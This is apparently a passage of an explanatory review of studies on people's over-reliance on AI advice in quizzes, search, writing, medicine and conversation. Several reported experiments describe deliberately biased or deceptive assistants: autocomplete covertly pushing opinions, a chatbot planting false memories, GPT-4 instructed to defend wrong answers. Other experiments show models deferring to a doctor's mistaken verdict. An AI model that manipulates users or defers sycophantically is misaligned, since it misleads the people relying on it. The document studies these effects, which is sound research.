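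Money made people somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, it reduced the average number of questions on which they asked for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. In the fifth, people could not avoid the advice, but correct answers doubled from 7 to 14 per cent, which suggests that more of them overrode it. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to do so. They had expected AI to weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" answers, but found no clear sign of this in any of the three experiments.

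Even so, people with money at stake answered far too often. With these payments, answering gains money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. The results of the fourth experiment imply that people lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and 3 cents without it, while declining every question would have cost them nothing. Money did little to reduce confidence. In the third experiment, people using AI reported average confidence of 73.5 out of 100 when money was at stake and 75.9 when it was not.

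The advice was too poor to make people better informed, but they may have been reasonable to stop saying "I don't know". They had no obvious way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, and someone who had found chatbots reliable in the past could sensibly have thought an answer was probably right. The experiments also cannot separate trust in AI from the appeal of a fluent answer or the ease of copying what is on the screen. Because there was almost no correct advice to reject, the experiments could not measure under-reliance.

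### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional model called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers had prepared the responses in mid-2024 using ChatGPT-4o and the search tool Perplexity. Some responses gave only the answer, while others added an explanation with supporting details, three links to sources, or both.

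| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. They also didn't record participants' own first answers, so some of this agreement may not be reliance. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

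Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. The best format depends on how often the model is right. Theta was right 50 per cent of the time, and sources alone led to the most correct final answers, about 53 per cent compared with 52 per cent for sources and explanations together. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, sources and explanations together would do better, at about 74 per cent compared with 69 per cent for sources alone.

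Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link, while 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for people who had links but didn't click. Careful people may click more, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links in this study led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, but a broken or misleading link might make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

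Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which was another clue that the answers were wrong. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. People still agreed with 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those that had consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance on three particular questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of this gap.

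### Searching through a model

Search engine users see several sources and have to put the answer together themselves. A model can do this for them, which saves time but may hide disagreements between the sources. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, compared the two in an experiment from spring 2023. They asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, based on the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used a search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose without links.

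People using the model took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using the search engine. On the first four pairs, which the model handled well, both groups chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On this pair, 47 per cent of the people using the model chose correctly, compared with 93 per cent of those using the search engine.

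According to the records of what people typed, 30 of the 51 people using the model asked only one question about the last pair of cars. The model gave 23 of them wrong information, and all 23 chose the wrong car. The 11 people who asked four or more questions all received accurate information and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong response asked again to check it. The two groups also rated their tools as about equally reliable, so the people the model had misled apparently didn't notice.

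GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a newer model may well answer correctly about the Toyota, so the 47 per cent is a poor guide to search tools in 2026. The finding about how people search may last longer. They split a comparison into parts when they had to, but often asked for the whole result at once when they could. If Omar asks a model his whole question at once, he has less chance to notice that one of the figures is for the wrong seat position.

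In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the measurements in answers from GPT-3, an older model that gave a probability for each piece of its text. They marked a measurement in red if its probability was 50 per cent or less. On the pair where the model tended to make mistakes, 26 per cent of people chose correctly without colours, 53 per cent with red marks, and 58 per cent when green also marked high confidence. Many people who saw red asked a follow-up question, but few did without the colours.

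Checking was unusually worthwhile in this set-up because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair. The red marks therefore often fell on real mistakes, and asking again brought up the right figures. A model can also be wrong about something to which it assigns a high probability, and the colours would then give false reassurance.

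### Warnings and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful. Each of the 400 participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or chickpeas in each of two photographed jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers prepared the advice to be good about as often as it was bad.

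One group saw the advice unmodified. A second group also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third saw the advice with red and pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A fourth saw an argument or calculation without the final answer, so they had to work out the model's recommendation.

For the law school questions, the two rates of appropriate reliance were as follows. The last column shows over-reliance.

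| Advice | Followed helpful advice | Rejected unhelpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 44% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 38% |
| With the answer withheld | 58% | 63% | 37% |

Highlighting cut over-reliance from 56 to 38 per cent, but it also cut the share of helpful advice that people followed from 66 to 52 per cent. Given 100 pieces of helpful advice and 100 pieces of unhelpful advice, people would make 110 good decisions with plain advice (66 + 44) and 114 with highlighting (52 + 62). An intervention can therefore reduce over-reliance but hardly improve appropriate reliance, because people become more reluctant to follow the model without getting much better at telling when it is wrong.

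With a more accurate model, the same change would do harm. If 90 of every 100 pieces of advice were helpful and people kept to the rates in the table, they would make about 64 good decisions with plain advice and 53 with highlighting. However, the drop in following helpful advice was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The experiment shows only that highlighting did not make people clearly more selective.

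The trade-off is clearer in the estimates of beans and chickpeas. When Bo and colleagues counted any noticeable move towards the advice as reliance, withholding the answer reduced the share of people who followed unhelpful advice from 85 to 57 per cent, and the share who followed helpful advice from 91 to 67 per cent. Participants had to finish a calculation to find out what the model recommended, and many may have decided that the bonus for a good estimate wasn't worth the effort.

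Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law school questions. This result is encouraging but tentative, because its p-value was 0.04 and Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without adjusting for them. They also point out that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer.

Highlighting worked much better for the cars than for the law school questions. In the car experiment, it marked the few numbers that determined the choice, and people could ask again. For the law school questions, Bo and colleagues' highlighting could fall on any word in an argument, and participants couldn't follow it up. A low probability may mean only that the model could have phrased something differently, which doesn't help a reader judge whether the argument is sound.

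### Suggestions that appear while people work

Programmers and writers also see model output they haven't asked for, as suggestions that continue what they are typing. In their review of earlier research, Spatharioti and colleagues describe an experiment in which programmers using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, finished in less than half the time others took. They also cite evidence that programmers' sense of their own productivity depends on how often they accept suggestions, not on how much of the suggested code survives in the final program. Feeling productive is therefore weak evidence that the suggestions were good.

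Programmers can at least run code to test it. The same review mentions a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that highlighting the code people were most likely to edit worked better than highlighting the code to which the model gave a low probability. This is probably because it directs attention to what may need changing.

Suggestions in an opinion piece are harder to test, because there may be no right answer. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared letter by letter, and the writer could accept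 it word by word or keep typing.

The assistant's suggestions affected both the posts and the opinions people reported in a survey afterwards. The posts alone would not show that anyone had changed their mind, since a hurried writer may accept text they don't believe. But according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), posts were heavily influenced even when people spent several minutes on them. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased.

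In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the average shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that views shifted even among people who ignored the suggestions.

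Reading someone else's arguments had a weaker effect, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. One explanation is that people who build on a suggestion come to see the view as their own. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The warnings worked less well than Bo and colleagues' disclaimer, perhaps because someone writing an opinion has no fact to verify.

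These experiments measure influence, which is not the same as over-reliance, since a suggestion may contain a good argument the writer hadn't considered. The researchers also made the assistants strongly one-sided, much as the film quiz used advice that was almost always wrong. The results show that suggestions can change people's opinions, but not how much an ordinary writing assistant changes them or how long the change lasts.

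*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how the influence works. It draws on 1,291 writing sessions with an assistant of the same kind, and on interviews with 19 other people as they watched replays of their own sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out what they wanted to say. The writers then turned to judging whether they agreed with the suggestion, and often developed its idea instead of returning to their own. They still felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

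Bhat and colleagues found that a topic was more likely to appear in the finished essay if a suggestion had raised it, even after they accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. This fits the finding that people can ignore a suggestion's wording and still be influenced by it. But influence may not explain all of the link, because the model bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed and may suggest a topic the writer was about to raise anyway.

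A writer's text can change without the writer's views changing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that extensive use of a model led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side on the question. Heavy users were also more likely to say that the writing was not in their own voice. Some of them may have kept their opinions but submitted essays that no longer expressed them.

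## Judging first or seeing the model's answer first

The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed often saw a suggestion before they had worked out what they wanted to say. Anyone who makes a decision with a model's help can likewise see its answer before or after forming their own. Suppose Priya, a hospital doctor, has a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath. She can ask a model for a diagnosis and then form her own view, or write down her own diagnosis before looking at the model's.

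### How each order can mislead

If Priya reads the model's answer first, it may anchor her, keeping her own judgement too close to it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recounts the classic demonstration, in which people saw a wheel of fortune stop on a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members are African countries. They guessed 25 per cent when the wheel stopped on 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped on 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

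A model's diagnosis is at least relevant, so Priya has good reason to consider it. But if the diagnosis is pneumonia, she may look for signs of pneumonia and stop before she thinks of a blood clot in the lung.

If Priya commits to a judgement first, she can compare it with the model's. Suppose that among 100 patients with a clot, she would miss 20 and the model would miss 10. If their mistakes are independent, the model will miss only two of Priya's 20. Its answer will differ from hers on the other 18, which gives her a reason to look again. In practice there would probably be fewer than 18 such disagreements, because both tend to miss the same difficult cases.

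This only helps if Priya is willing to change her mind, and she may defend a diagnosis she has already written down. In the experiments where people moved less than halfway towards advice, they had committed to an estimate first.

### Cognitive forcing

Before language models were in common use, researchers tried to make people think before accepting a machine's advice. They borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where the term refers to measures that interrupt a quick decision, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis.

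Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time, gave them advice with an explanation. Some people saw the advice at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

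| | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Advice with cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Over all the questions, forcing made almost no difference, so people must have done worse with it when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases they picked the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without it.

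The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people commit to an answer first over having them wait 30 seconds. Forcing made people better at spotting the right ingredient, whether or not they enjoy demanding mental work. On the full task, which also included choosing the best replacement, it clearly helped only people who enjoy such work.

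People rated the forcing designs as more complex than designs that showed the advice at once (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Average ratings of trust and of willingness to use the system were only slightly lower with forcing, and the differences could be due to chance. The conclusion rests mainly on the finding that people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. That could also happen if people who trust the system more follow its bad advice whatever the design.

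### Time to think first

Committing first takes time, which people don't always have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to play a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water pollution case. Participants had seven documents, some of them unreliable or irrelevant, and wrote an essay justifying their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for errors.

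| Access to GPT-4o | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed, but no two groups' scores differed significantly. The overall change in pattern between 10 and 30 minutes was still very unlikely to be due to chance.

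The essays suggest that anchoring is the reason. Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments in each essay that did not appear in the model's replies to that person. People who had the model only at the start averaged 0.28 more of these arguments when given 30 minutes instead of 10, compared with 1.80 more for people who had it only at the end. With 30 minutes, the first group had 20 minutes to themselves after the model became unavailable, but they apparently made little use of them.

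Late access to the model did not raise scores above those of people who worked alone for 30 minutes, but it made the essays more balanced. The average gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer was 3.42 with late access and 4.41 without the model. Eight people had written only arguments against the offer before they consulted the model. They then used it to find what their essays lacked, and added an average of about two arguments in favour.

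### The model as first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of the two orders in medicine. In December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Other doctors marked the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

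The researchers assigned 27 of the doctors to use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis and either revised their answers or kept them. In both groups, the system could also summarise where the doctor and the model agreed and disagreed.

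| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Model as second opinion | 82% |
| Model as first opinion | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Doctors scored higher with either order than with ordinary resources. The three-point gap between the two orders was not significant (p = 0.22), but the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 10 points, so order may still matter. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference.

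One explanation is that doctors who had committed to a diagnosis were reluctant to give it up. But after seeing the model's analysis, they improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 of 146 cases and made them worse in 12. The groups also differed in their access to the summary. Doctors who had answered first were supposed to see it automatically, but the system left it out in 10 per cent of the second-opinion cases. The other doctors could choose whether to see it.

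The model's advice was good, which probably favoured the doctors who saw it first. The model alone scored 12 points higher than doctors with ordinary resources, so a doctor who stayed close to its answer would usually have done well. The trial therefore shows what happens when people anchor on good advice, and the results could be quite different if the advice were bad.

The 75 per cent baseline also comes from the first answers of the doctors who later got a second opinion, so their rise to 82 per cent includes any benefit of looking at the case again. Measuring that benefit would have required a group that reviewed its answers without AI.

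### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how deliberate errors in a model's advice affect physicians' diagnoses. The researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases.

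The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of it came from the three altered cases, the physicians lost about 28 points on each of those. The physicians could choose whether and when to look at the advice, so the trial measured the effect of wrong advice, not the effect of seeing advice before or after judging.

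Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that any wrong information harms reasoning. A colleague's mistaken note may also mislead a physician, but that would not be automation bias.

The trial can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both of its groups had advice from ChatGPT. Researchers would need a third group that received the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but believed they came from a human colleague. If that group's performance fell just as much, the wrong information would be enough to explain the result. If it fell less, the physicians in the trial must have trusted the advice more because it came from ChatGPT.

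A group without recommendations would let researchers test a separate question, whether physicians do worse with flawed advice than with none. Other research suggests that they can. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy well below the level people reached without AI. This is evidence of over-reliance, but it doesn't show that the same advice from a person would have done less harm.

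Experience offers some protection against an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The two groups were about equally accurate without a misleading suggestion, so the experienced radiologists' advantage was mainly that they followed wrong suggestions less often.

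In a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

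The traffic light may have made the physicians think harder, as cognitive forcing is meant to do. But it also gave them new evidence about which recommendations were wrong, and that evidence could have helped them even if they didn't think any harder.

### The model can anchor on the person

A doctor who answers first and then shares her answer with the model may protect her own judgement but influence the model's. Everett's team noticed signs of this in their transcripts. They had told the model to analyse each case before it considered the doctor's answers, so those answers should have made no difference. They compared the model's output with doctors' first answers in a sample of 58 cases. The model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when it had received the doctor's answers, and in 3 per cent when it had not.

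This could also explain why the second-opinion group did worse on final diagnoses and next steps. The doctors may have been open to new ideas but received fewer, because the model was repeating their own. But the sample covered only two of the six cases, and the researchers made the comparison after seeing the pattern.

Chappidi and colleagues, who identified the 17 roles for models, ran a more controlled test with no human participants. They gave GPT-4o 100 reports of chest scans and asked whether each patient had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Half did. The researchers had excluded reports containing the word "embolism" or a related term to avoid easy cases. They submitted each report several times: without a doctor's verdict, with a statement that a doctor had judged it positive, and with a statement that a doctor had judged it negative.

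| Doctor's verdict in the prompt | Embolisms found (of 50) | Healthy patients cleared (of 50) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 49 | 0.88 |
| Positive | 45 | 49 | 0.90 |
| Negative | 40 | 50 | 0.80 |

Sensitivity is the share of real embolisms that the model found. Changing the doctor's verdict from positive to negative changed GPT-4o's answer on six reports, each time toward the doctor's view. Five of those six patients had an embolism. The difference between a positive and a negative verdict was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the difference between a negative verdict and no verdict was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

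The effect was modest, and GPT-4o still contradicted the doctor on most of the embolisms. But the four extra misses came when a doctor had overlooked a clot and asked the model to check, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

GPT-4o agreed with the negative verdict on 60 reports and with the positive one on 46, although the paper's table of agreement rates appears to swap these figures. GPT-4o called 55 reports negative without any verdict, so most of its agreement with the negative verdict was not deference. In another version of the test, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether an AI model's prediction was accurate. Whether that prediction was positive or negative made no significant difference to GPT-4o's diagnoses. GPT-4o may defer more to doctors than to other software, but the two prompts also asked different questions, which could explain the different results.

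Newer models seem less easily swayed by a user's judgment. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They recorded each model's own list of possible diagnoses. They then added a doctor's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, and told the model to do its own analysis anyway. The share of lists that included the correct diagnosis fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. It fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, by 10.4 for GPT-5 with no extra reasoning, and hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro. Later models have replaced all of these, so the figures show how much the effect can vary, not how large it is now.

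When the doctor's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models' lists included it 20.4 points more often. A model could improve its score this way by copying the doctor's list, so the increase is not necessarily a sign of successful teamwork.

A model that rarely changes its answer when challenged may also fail to correct its mistakes. When GPT-5 used more reasoning, it abandoned a correct diagnosis only about 6 or 7 per cent of the time after a doctor argued for a plausible wrong one. But when it was wrong and a doctor argued for the correct diagnosis, it changed its answer only about 27 per cent of the time.

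When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the doctor was not confident in her reasoning, the three models they tried it on regained the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input. For models that conform easily to the doctor's view, they recommend getting the model's analysis before entering the doctor's.

Priya could instead write down her diagnosis before reading the model's analysis. She would give the model the patient's details without her diagnosis, then compare the two answers. A few of the doctors in Everett's second-opinion group did something like this by mistake when they pasted in the case and forgot to include their own answers. Hospital software could make this routine by requesting the model's analysis in the background and hiding it until the doctor has recorded a diagnosis.

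A model's second opinion is independent only if the first opinion doesn't influence it, and leaving the diagnosis out of the prompt may not be enough to ensure that. In these experiments, the researchers supplied the case descriptions, but in practice Priya might write her own. If she suspects pneumonia, she may describe the patient's cough in detail and leave out the swollen leg that suggests a clot. The model could then repeat her mistake even though she didn't include her diagnosis.

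## Working through a problem in conversation

In a conversation, people can repair a poor first prompt. Priya could mention the swollen leg in her second message, or the model could ask about it. Now suppose that Daniel has moved out of a rented flat and his landlord won't return the deposit. He could ask a model one question about the rules, or he could spend half an hour describing the flat, asking about each deduction and drafting a letter. The longer conversation adds four things that could affect how much he relies on the model:

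- The replies fit his case more closely. That should help if his account is complete, but a one-sided account may lead to one-sided advice that looks more relevant than a general answer would.
- The model writes like a person, perhaps a sympathetic one. Its manner is no evidence of whether Daniel is entitled to the money, so any trust it creates should raise over-reliance when the model is wrong.
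- Daniel can probe the answers. This should lower over-reliance if the replies help him tell right answers from wrong ones.
- His ideas and the model's become mixed. He may come to think he already knew something the model told him, or treat his own assumption as confirmed because the model repeated it. Both should raise over-reliance.

### Tailoring and shared ideas

*DLawBench* (2026), a test of models in simulated legal consultations, includes an example of tailoring that went wrong. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 out of 1 for covering the relevant facts and 1 for reporting them faithfully. Yet it based its advice on the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, without first checking whether the contract or company policy promised the bonus. In a second case study, a model filled in unknown facts in a way that made the client's claim look stronger.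 Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they show that a model can ask many good questions and still adopt the client's wrong approach to the case.

The evidence on mixed ideas is more indirect. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which people read an article and then talked with a chatbot that slipped in false details. They formed false memories and became less confident in their accurate ones. However, the chatbot was designed to mislead them, and the article didn't matter to them personally. Daniel would probably remember the state of his own kitchen better than they remembered the article, though he might be less sure what his lease says about cleaning.

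People also take ideas away from ordinary conversations, as *Deflecting the Value Compass* found with advice on dilemmas. Neither experiment tested whether people lose track of who contributed what over a long conversation. But a chat leaves a transcript, so Daniel could scroll back and check whether the claim about cleaning came from him.

### The effect of a human manner

Liao and Sundar (2026, *Chat but Verify*) tested whether a conversational style makes false information more believable. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one prompt from a list and received incorrect information in either a more or a less conversational style (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

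People found the more conversational assistant more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to its style, which made people less likely to apply the "negative machine heuristic", a belief that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement.

The experiment also compared four versions of the screen. One had no verification tool, and another had a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. The other two had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which was required in one version and optional in the other. The icon alone did not reduce trust, but people who clicked a button trusted the assistant less. Nearly half of the people with the optional button clicked it. Some of them may have been suspicious already, so the required button is the fairer test of whether checking reduces trust.

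Each person sent only one prompt, so the experiment measured the effect of manner, not of a longer exchange. It measured credibility, which is closer to trust than to reliance. Because the assistant was always wrong, the experiment could not show whether the buttons would also reduce trust in correct answers.

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, ran two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants read or heard passages on general knowledge, half of them accurate and half containing errors or contradictions. The wording was the same whether a passage appeared as a static encyclopedia page, appeared in a video of a chatbot typing, or was spoken by a voice assistant. In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate passages from flawed ones when they heard them than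 when they read the static page.

The result for typed chat was less consistent. People did significantly worse with it than with the static page in the second experiment (p = 0.029) but not in the first (p = 0.212). Removing the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia made no difference, so the effect does not seem to depend on a brand's reputation. However, participants only watched or listened, so they could not ask the chatbot about any contradictions they noticed.

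A conversational format may make text more credible even when people know that a human wrote it. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) gave 405 people in Poland two true and two false health claims. One false claim promoted urine therapy, and the other was that 80 per cent of patients with high blood pressure need no medication. People rated the false claims as more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an online article, but a forum post had a similar effect. This suggests that the format can have this effect without any special trust in AI, although the study used only two false claims and most participants were students.

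Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warmer chatbot led people to agree more often with its incorrect answers. Participants had fact-checking tools, which some always used and others never did. A warm tone could therefore do the most harm to people who never check, however good the tools are.

### A conversation compared with a dashboard

People who ask a chatbot about data get a reply, whereas dashboard users have to work out the answer from charts and tables. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries answer questions about a simulated factory, each using either a chatbot running on GPT-4o or a dashboard. Both tools gave access to the same data on machines, alarms and maintenance.

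The managers completed three tasks, from easiest to hardest. In the first, they had to find the day with the lowest consumption, and in the later ones they had to combine more information. The table shows the accuracy scores and average times estimated by the researchers' statistical models.

| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
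| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Across all three tasks, neither accuracy nor time differed significantly between the two groups. Chatbot users were clearly faster on the easy task, and their advantage in accuracy shrank significantly between the easy task and the hard one. Dashboard users' small leads on the hard task could be due to chance. The later tasks had no single correct solution, so their accuracy scores measure how closely people matched the researchers' preferred answers.

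People found the chatbot less mentally demanding than the dashboard. The difference more than halved between the first task and the third. Figliè and colleagues' estimates still show a clear difference on the hard task, although they write in their discussion that it disappeared. Chatbot users felt they had worked less hard on that task than dashboard users, but they were no more accurate. How easy Daniel finds a conversation is therefore a poor guide to whether his answer is right.

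Although the chatbot took less effort to use, managers who used it were about as willing as dashboard users to make a decision based solely on what they had learned. They were more willing than dashboard users to act once they had verified the information with another analytical tool. These are stated intentions, measured with questions that researchers have not yet validated, so they don't show how often anyone would follow a wrong answer.

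Figliè and colleagues suggest that dashboards become more useful as tasks get harder because they keep many figures in view at once. A chatbot user has to remember earlier replies or scroll back to them, and cannot directly see the evidence behind an answer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how thoroughly people inspected the evidence. The hard task also came last for everyone, after dashboard users had gained practice with an interface that takes longer to learn. One of the researchers holds a senior role at Zerynth, whose analytics platform inspired parts of the dashboard.

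A combined design might keep the advantages of both. The chatbot could answer the question and then open the chart with the relevant figures, so the user can check them without searching for them.

### Behaviour linked with over-reliance

The comparison with a dashboard shows how people performed, but not what they did while they worked. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded 77 people using GPT-4 for three kinds of task: ranking 15 items by importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers, including 11 errors about the article and 20 about the trip, and to defend them if anyone objected.

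A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. Liu and colleagues cut these logs into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds. A neural network reduced each stretch to a short list of numbers, and an algorithm sorted stretches with similar numbers into 154 groups. The researchers kept the 54 groups for which the level of over-reliance was similar in data set aside for testing, and found 18 with significantly high or low over-reliance. They then read typical sequences from the groups alongside participants' accounts of how they had worked.

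| Behaviour | With high over-reliance | With low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes followed by edits |
| Reading the task (article and trip) | No early period of focused reading | Focused reading near the start |
| Consulting the model (survival) | Returned to its answer for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
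| Editing (article) | Moved quickly to large blocks of text | Changed particular words and phrases |
| Hesitating (survival) | Paused, questioned the model, then accepted its answer | Pattern did not appear |

The last pattern matters most for the idea that probing protects people. Only nine participants fit it, but they did not accept the answers blindly. One pointed out in a question that there is no air on the moon. Another described discussing a disagreement with the model and said "it convinced me". These people noticed a possible problem but raised it with the same model that had made the error.

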